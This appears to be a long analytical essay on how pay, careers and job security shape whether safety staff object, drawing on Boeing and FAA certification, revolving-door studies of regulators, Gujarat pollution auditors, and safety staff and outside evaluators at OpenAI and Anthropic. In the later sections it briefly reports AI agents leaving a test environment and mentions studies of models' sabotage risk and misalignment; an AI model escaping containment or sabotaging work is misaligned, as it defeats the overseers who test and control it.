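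Pierson retired early that August. His warning shows the obstacles a safety objection faced inside Boeing, but it was not a missed chance to prevent the crashes, because the investigations traced them mainly to the design of MCAS, which he had known nothing about. The company could still halt work when a problem was clear enough. In May 2017 it suspended MAX test flights because of possibly defective engine parts, though it delivered the first plane to an airline less than a week later.

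### FAA managers and their specialists

The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor. In one case, the specialists wanted better protection for the cable that moves the MAX's rudder because they feared that fragments from a broken engine could cut it. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical, and FAA managers accepted the existing design.

The other dispute was about lightning protection on the 787. Boeing had removed copper foil that protected parts of the wing, and FAA specialists rejected the change. Boeing appealed to FAA managers, who approved it. By then the company had built about 40 planes without the foil.

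Neither decision caused the MAX crashes, and the managers may have been right about the engineering. Managers are supposed to overrule specialists who are too cautious. The cases are troubling because Boeing could appeal to the specialists' managers and win. Merrell tried the same with Kelsey, but her superior backed her.

The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. Instead, it issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the plane wrongly pushed its nose down, and left the plane in service while Boeing worked on new software. The agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. Officials were relying on the fix to arrive before the next crash. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and other countries then grounded the plane before the United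 States did.

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee called this regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the industry it oversaw. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was more forgiving, and reported that the experts it interviewed did not think a full review of the MAX as a new design would have made it safer.

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. It settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period when most of the violations occurred, so the penalty was too small to change its incentives much.

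In early 2020, MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, reported on its survey of the FAA's aviation safety employees. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. More than half of the respondents who worked on aircraft certification believed that outside influence was affecting safety decisions, and only about half expected the agency to address safety concerns. Some employees also cited fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting problems.

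The questions differed from those in Boeing's survey, so the percentages do not show which workforce was under more pressure. But FAA specialists, who owned no Boeing shares, still felt that Boeing's interests were influencing decisions about their work, and the pressure came through their own managers.

One reason may be that until 1996 Congress required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Ronnie Gipson, an aviation lawyer whom the committee quotes, thinks the FAA's way of approving changes to existing designs is left over from that double mandate. An agency can also come to see a major manufacturer's success as part of its job even if Congress never tells it to.

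### Changes since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the power to approve the people inside a manufacturer who act on its behalf, now called unit members. It also banned interference with their work and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The law was meant to lower f, the chance of losing one's job for objecting, without changing who paid the salary.

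The Act also required an outside review, which an FAA expert panel published in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and visits to six Boeing sites. Members of the approval unit still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Some employees said they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Contractors in the unit felt that Boeing's scrutiny of their work depended on whether their reports were positive.

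Withholding a raise is harder to prove as retaliation than firing someone, and harder for a law to prevent. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but a member of the Senate Commerce Committee said at a hearing on the report that interference was still occurring. The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled unit members' findings, so an employee who resisted the company could not count on the regulator's support. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing and seven for the agency, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

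The FAA has since returned some of the delegated work to Boeing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual airplane is safe to fly, and is separate from design approval. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From the end of September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. On 20 July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing all of them because eight months of data showed comparable findings whether Boeing or the FAA did the work.

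This comparison of public and private staff is fairer than most, because both checked the same types of airplane. It suggests that company inspectors can be as careful as government ones at routine checks. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that a good record would restore the company's authority. The FAA also had a reason to welcome the result, since it wanted its own inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of production. And routine checks reveal little about what an inspector would do if a senior manager demanded a certificate for a doubtful plane.

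Boeing is also building more planes. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the model to 38 a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The agency has kept more of the work on design approvals for itself. When the FAA (2026) certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical systems.

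### Technical staff and managers

In all of these disputes, people on the same payroll disagreed.

| Dispute | Wanted to wait or change the design | Wanted to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | NASA managers, then Thiokol's executives |
| Images of Columbia's wing, 2003 | Shuttle engineers | NASA managers |
| 737 MAX rudder cable | FAA specialists | Boeing and FAA managers |
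| 787 lightning protection | FAA specialists | Boeing and FAA managers |
| Pause at the Renton plant, 2018 | Ed Pierson and some work groups | Boeing's senior managers |

In every case in the table, the people who wanted to go ahead won. That is partly because investigators study disasters. When engineers object and managers agree with them, there is usually no accident and no inquiry, so the table can't show how often this happens.

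The division has exceptions. Pierson and McDonald were managers, and Lovingood, a NASA manager, was ready to call off the launch. Hardy had a senior engineering job but supported the case for launching. Most of the people who wanted to go ahead were responsible for a schedule, a budget or relations with another organization. Those who wanted to wait were mostly closer to the hardware, and a delay would not have counted against them in the same way.

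A person's employer is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will support a hold. NASA had a launch schedule to keep and a budget to defend, and the FAA's leaders wanted the aviation industry to succeed. A government that wants to lead in AI gives managers at its testing agency a similar reason to avoid delays, even though the agency sells nothing.

Lund is the clearest example because he took both sides on the same night. He recommended against the launch when he was speaking for the engineers, but two hours later, at 11 p.m., he supported it after Mason asked him to think like a manager. He had the same employer and almost the same data both times.

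## Bank examiners, securities lawyers and factory auditors

How people respond to pressure can also depend on what job they want next and who pays them now, whether they work for a government or a company. A government tester may want to join an AI company later, and a private auditor may depend on fees from the company being audited. Economists have studied both situations, mostly in finance and pollution control.

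### Two predictions about the next job

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. The usual fear is that regulators go easy on firms that might hire them. According to PBS, Sheila Bair, a former US bank regulator, wants to ban regulators for life from working for financial institutions they have regulated.

The revolving door may make regulators stricter. If private employers want people who know the rules well, a regulator can demonstrate that knowledge by winning hard cases. Economists call this the human-capital hypothesis. They call the opposite prediction, that the revolving door makes regulators more lenient, the rent-seeking hypothesis.

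The earlier condition for objecting can accommodate both. Let N be how much more a job at a lab is worth to the tester than the present job. Let k be how much objecting lowers the chance of getting it, by annoying the lab, and h how much objecting raises that chance, by showing skill. The tester objects when

m·q·D > f·V + q·e·S + (k − h)·N

In the earlier table, the protected government tester had a q (the chance that objecting changes the decision) of 0.02 and a threshold of $500,000. The lab job was worth $2.5 million more than the tester's. If objecting lowers the tester's chance of getting such a job by one percentage point, the threshold rises to $1.75 million, which is above the lab researcher's $1.6 million. If objecting raises the chance by 0.4 points, the threshold falls to zero, and the tester would object for career reasons alone. These numbers are invented, but the sign of k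 − h is important because when q is low, even a small effect on job prospects can outweigh everything else.

### Lawyers who left the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law on financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended in 2011, 58 percent were still at the SEC, 31 percent had left for private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere.

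The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They did not count victories, because 93 percent of the cases ended in a settlement, which can be harsh or mild.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms were about as tough as the others, except that they obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer for those who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in the number of such cases a firm handled was associated with 28 percent higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 percent more likely, though the last result is marginally significant.

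This is the opposite of what the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts. The results held after deHaan and colleagues controlled for law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which makes it less likely that the best lawyers simply won more and got better offers. The hypothesis did fit some lawyers, whose contacts may have been worth more than their skill. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

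The study's main weakness is that it starts after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped the matter earlier. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. The researchers found no extra leniency in heavily publicized cases, which would have been hard to drop quietly, but this is only indirect evidence against such early leniency. An AI tester could similarly be lenient early on by not running a test that might produce a bad result.

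The study also leaves out the SEC's senior leadership. In POGO's *Retiring SEC Lawyer Revolving Door Causes Weak Enforcement*, Kidney, a departing lawyer, blamed "ticket-punching" managers for the agency's timidity. One man's complaint is weak evidence, but it fits the disputes at NASA and the FAA, where managers were also less willing than their specialists to impose delays.

Law firms are an imperfect comparison for AI labs because tough enforcement brings a defense firm more clients, while a strict tester costs a lab money. Credit-rating analysts who took jobs at companies they had rated are a closer match. According to research by Cornaggia and others, cited by deHaan and colleagues, these analysts tended to be tough raters except in their last year before leaving. That suggests the risk of leniency is greatest once a tester has a particular job in mind.

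### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) draws on the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators. Both arrivals and departures were higher when enforcement was intense, although departures were much smaller in number. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was lax. The researchers concluded that the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules in government and then sell that knowledge to banks.

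The data show when people moved, but not how they treated a particular bank, so individual favors could go undetected. People who post CVs online may also be more interested in changing jobs than those who don't.

The same research found that bank regulators were increasingly hard to keep. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The most educated left soonest. Lucca and colleagues warned that restricting moves to industry could make it even harder to attract and keep able people.

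Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) covered 994 publicly traded financial firms, 31 percent of which had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator, according to the summary in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Former regulators also earned a salary premium.

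Investors would welcome a former regulator who brought either influence or expertise. Measures of the firm's risk fell in the quarter after the hire and its risk management increased, which suggests expertise. These changes were strongest for hires from agencies that directly monitor financial risk. But a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator to help, so the hire may not have caused the change. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement after a hire, although they could observe only public actions.

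### Drug reviewers and a salary threshold

Drug reviewers who leave the FDA often go to work for the industry they regulated. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs from 2001 to 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

Prasad told The Scientist that the prospect of such a job might make a reviewer want "to get along, to move things through". The research shows that many reviewers had a reason to please the industry, but it found no impropriety and did not test whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient than those who stayed.

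Federal payrolls provide better evidence that future jobs affect behavior. US officials whose base salary passes a threshold face limits on the work they can do after leaving government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used records on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold, mostly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials were apparently giving up pay to avoid the limits.

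The limits seem to have a small effect on enforcement. The same researchers estimate that abolishing them would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient, according to LeBow College of Business' *Closing the Revolving Door*. They also estimate that tightening the limits would reduce the supply of people willing to work in government by only 0.14 percent, which makes Lucca's warning about recruitment look less serious. But that is an average for a large and varied workforce, and an AI specialist with an offer from a lab might be much more sensitive to such limits.

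Wanting a private job does not seem to make regulators lenient overall. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who don't. This is compatible with the payroll evidence, because a regulator could be strict in most cases and lenient in the few that affect a likely employer. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that limits on former officials should depend on the agency they left and the role they took. For AI, banning government staff from testing a company while discussing a job there would address the clearest risk without closing off careers in industry.

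### Promotion inside the agency

The next job may also be a promotion within government. Kalmenovitz (*Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, 2019) studied 3,178 cases and all 1,914 attorneys who worked in SEC enforcement between 2002 and 2017. Attorneys who had filed a case had a 58.1 percent chance of promotion, compared with 46.4 percent for those who hadn't, according to LeBow College of Business' *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2022).

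Kalmenovitz measured each attorney's incentive as the pay raise that promotion would bring, which averaged 23 percent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of this incentive raised the probability of filing a case by 11 percentage points. Stronger incentives also led to more complex cases, more serious allegations and tougher settlements, which suggests that attorneys were not simply filing easy cases to win promotion.

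Ambitious attorneys might simply end up in positions with larger potential raises. To check this, Kalmenovitz used the SEC's 2002 move to a new pay scale, when it rounded each salary up to the nearest step. Attorneys who happened to get a larger increase had less to gain from promotion, and they filed fewer cases.

So public employees respond to career incentives, and at the SEC those incentives favor strictness. A testing agency could reward staff for finding dangers in models, or for finishing on time and staying on good terms with the labs. In the second case, career incentives would discourage staff from holding a release, however much they cared about safety when they joined.

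A newer SEC study gives more support to the idea that government attracts people with different motives. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) examined 4,500 SEC attorneys between 1996 and 2023. A typical attorney could earn $164,000 more a year in the private sector. Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one and were 21 to 27 percent less likely to leave than Republicans of the same rank in the same office. When the SEC raised pay by more than 30 percent in 2001–02, departures fell more among Republicans than among Democrats.

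The researchers attribute this to Democrats' stronger preference for public service. Party is a rough proxy for that preference, since Democrats also tend to favor regulation more. But the response to the pay rise suggests that low pay selects for people who care less about money.

Differences between supervising attorneys also accounted for 18 to 28 percent of the variation in monetary sanctions, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the SEC's chair and regional office combined. When the supervisor and the defendant had different politics, sanctions averaged $10.7 million more, even for the same type of violation. This doesn't fit Prendergast's assumption that bias affects only how hard officials look. If AI testers' politics influenced their findings in the same way, a government of the other party would have an excuse to ignore those findings.

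### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid a private auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

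Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. From 2009, they ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept the choice.
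2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated measurements at plants in both groups to see how truthful the auditors were.

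| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust (fine particles from the factory's boiler), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

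Duflo and colleagues could rule out better auditors joining the new system as the main explanation, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

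The regulator's behavior probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in response to more than 70 percent of the worst violations, those over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of small ones. Truthful reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A truthful report on an AI model would likewise do little if nobody with authority over the release acted on it.

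The auditors were private employees throughout. They had no civil service protection and weren't recruited for public service motivation, yet the same firms became much more truthful when the arrangement changed. Danish students who favored public administration cheated about a fifth less than the others in the dice game. The two measures are very different, but the Gujarat result suggests that changing how auditors work can matter more than recruiting a different kind of person.

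### How much was due to the source of pay

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed to the improvement. The changes also depend on each other. A central fund would achieve little if factories could still choose lenient auditors, as would a higher fee if nobody checked the auditors' work.

There is some evidence on the effects of the separate parts. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the new system relative to the old. The timing was not random, so something else could have contributed. Accuracy pay is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than not measuring at all, while the gap between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's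 profit would still have gained by inventing the readings. Fear of losing future work probably provided the rest of the incentive, though some auditors may have preferred to be honest once they could afford it.

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Both agencies were private, so government employment can't explain the difference, though the study was not an experiment.

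The level of pay seems to matter less than whether anyone checks the work. In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when audits were reasonably likely. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund would therefore copy only part of what Gujarat did. In 2015 the state went further and introduced software that randomly assigns auditors to factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which factory.

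Gujarat's auditors had an easier job than AI evaluators in one respect, because they measured known pollutants against fixed limits and a second team could repeat the measurements. A second team could also rerun many tests of an AI model if the company gave it the same access. But two honest teams could disagree about whether the model's safeguards were good enough, and it is hard to tie evaluators' pay to accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

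## Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety staff at AI companies resemble Gujarat's auditors under the old system, because the company whose product they check also pays them. Their position is stronger in some ways, because few people can do their job, rival labs want to hire them, and they see a model's faults before any outsider does. But they usually also hold equity in the company.

### What safety staff can do

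Safety staff have most influence over the evidence. They design and run the tests and write up the results, and executives who want to release a model have to address their findings. At Anthropic, one safety team sometimes checks another's work. When METR reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it also received an internal review of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

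Commercial pressure can affect researchers even earlier, when they choose what to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and argued that business incentives increasingly shape what company researchers investigate. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. But only 6 percent of university papers did, so working for a company can explain only a small part of the neglect.

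Staff then advise the chief executive, who makes the final decision alone at OpenAI and jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. A researcher whose advice is rejected can raise the concern above the chief executive. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024 that can delay a release, and Anthropic's staff can use its anonymous reporting channel.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "control" for people who can stop a decision while stopping it still makes a difference. They count warning, auditing and publishing as something less, so they would not call a researcher's part in this "control". Their model is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the countdown. Thiokol had almost that power before the 1986 Challenger launch, but its own executives gave it up, so it also matters who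 holds the veto.

A researcher who has run out of internal options can resign, speak publicly, or do both. When a researcher resigns, the company loses an expert but also an internal critic. The resignation's effect on a release then depends on whether anyone outside the company notices.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced their board to reverse a decision, though it concerned the company's leadership and not a release. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The board agreed to his return that week.

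The employees had a financial reason to sign. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Signing carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

But many of them also believed in Altman, or resented a board that would not explain itself. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, publicly called on the board to resign in November. He evidently cared about safety then, because six months later he quit over what he saw as OpenAI's neglect of it. The letter can't show how much money mattered, because early employees tended to have both the most equity and the longest ties to Altman.

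OpenAI's exit agreements are better evidence of how staff respond to financial pressure. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from their promises.

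Former employees owed the company little loyalty, so if they kept quiet, money is the most likely reason. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many kept quiet, partly because the agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. At least one, Kokotajlo, was willing to give up a fortune to be able to speak.

Leike resigned the same month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He acted against any loyalty he felt to OpenAI, but leaving did not end his career, and within two weeks he was working at Anthropic.

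Also in May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o. The *Washington Post* later reported that the company had compressed its tests for severe risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Executives put pressure on the testers by setting a date, much as Congress did at the FDA, and could have done so even if the testers had owned no shares in the company.

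In June, 13 people published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. They wanted companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, let staff take concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They evidently thought that objecting could harm them, but it is unclear from the letter whether they feared more for their shares, their jobs or their friendships at work.

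### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision to the model's ability in tests to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered the model only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. These organizations included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

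Safety staff had already briefly held the model back once. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, the first it had ever done, before letting employees use the model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

The card is less clear about who made the decision in April. It uses "we" throughout and names no individual. In-house experts wrote up their findings about the model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how those findings changed the company's overall assessment of risk. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The card says the decision to restrict Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

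Anthropic held the model back even though its formal safety process did not require it to. Whoever made that decision deserves credit, but a different chief executive could have released the model without breaking the policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every such decision to have a named owner, so that someone can later ask the owner why they made it.

Anthropic faced commercial pressure but had ways to soften it. Although it gave up general sales of its best model, it let some of the world's largest technology firms use it. It also treated the restriction as a way to gain time. When it later expanded the program, it said it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to prepare before then. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which rested on a general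 fear of what the model might do. Anthropic's decision rested on a specific danger that its own staff had demonstrated, which is harder for an impatient executive to dismiss.

No public evidence suggests that staff and executives disagreed about Mythos, so the case, like OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, is weak evidence on whether staff could have stopped a release their leaders wanted.

### One researcher leaves and another stays

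Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on a safety team. Stanciuc (2026) summarizes his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

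Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Its employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, so he gave up shares in a company that was about to go public. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested.

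Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence about how Anthropic made decisions. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He stayed at Anthropic and said he believed the company was trying its best.

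Both men spoke at an awkward time for Anthropic. The State of AI reports that the company expected to publish its share prospectus later that month, and that bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Hubinger had more influence to lose than Coxon, and probably more equity, but he kept his job. Senior staff at Anthropic can apparently say alarming things about AI in general without being fired.

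Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month saying the industry must slow down, so Hubinger was not contradicting his boss. Opposing a particular product would be a harder test. Anthropic had also largely escaped such criticism until then. Fortune (2026) reports that most earlier public resignations were aimed at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in which AI agents left a test environment. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

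The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Korbak says the company told him orally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident, and it has not published details.

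The three wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied wrongdoing and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reasons for the firings, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either. That uncertainty alone could discourage employees from objecting. In the earlier table, a lab researcher with equity had a one-in-ten chance of losing the job for objecting and a threshold of $1.6 million. If the firings led that researcher to think the chance was one in five, the threshold would rise to $3.1 million, even if OpenAI had fired all three people for good cause.

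### Legal protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI company staff the protection that the "right to warn" letter asked for. It forbids frontier model developers from punishing an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true but does not have to prove it.

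If the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The law has large gaps.

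- It covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify.
- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not protect posts on social media, conversations with journalists or disclosures to an outside evaluator.
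- It cannot make anyone act on the report, so objecting becomes safer but no more likely to succeed.

SB 53 would therefore probably not protect a researcher fired for telling METR too much. Other laws may fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected illegality to the government or a superior, whatever their job. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that their company has misled its shareholders, and this protection has applied at Anthropic since November. If a company told investors that a model was safe and its own researchers knew otherwise, the federal law could matter more than SB 53.

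### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Evaluators had wanted this for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because dangerous behavior can arise during development or internal use. An embedded evaluator would see evidence almost as early as lab staff do, without owning shares in the lab.

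Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized that the METR team could publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require the team to remove some sensitive findings.

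In November, the first big report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

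An earlier METR review had weaker formal terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the reviewers worked only from an internal report. Embedded evaluators see many more commercial secrets, so the company has more to remove. Readers of the November report can't check most of the evidence behind it, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

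OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

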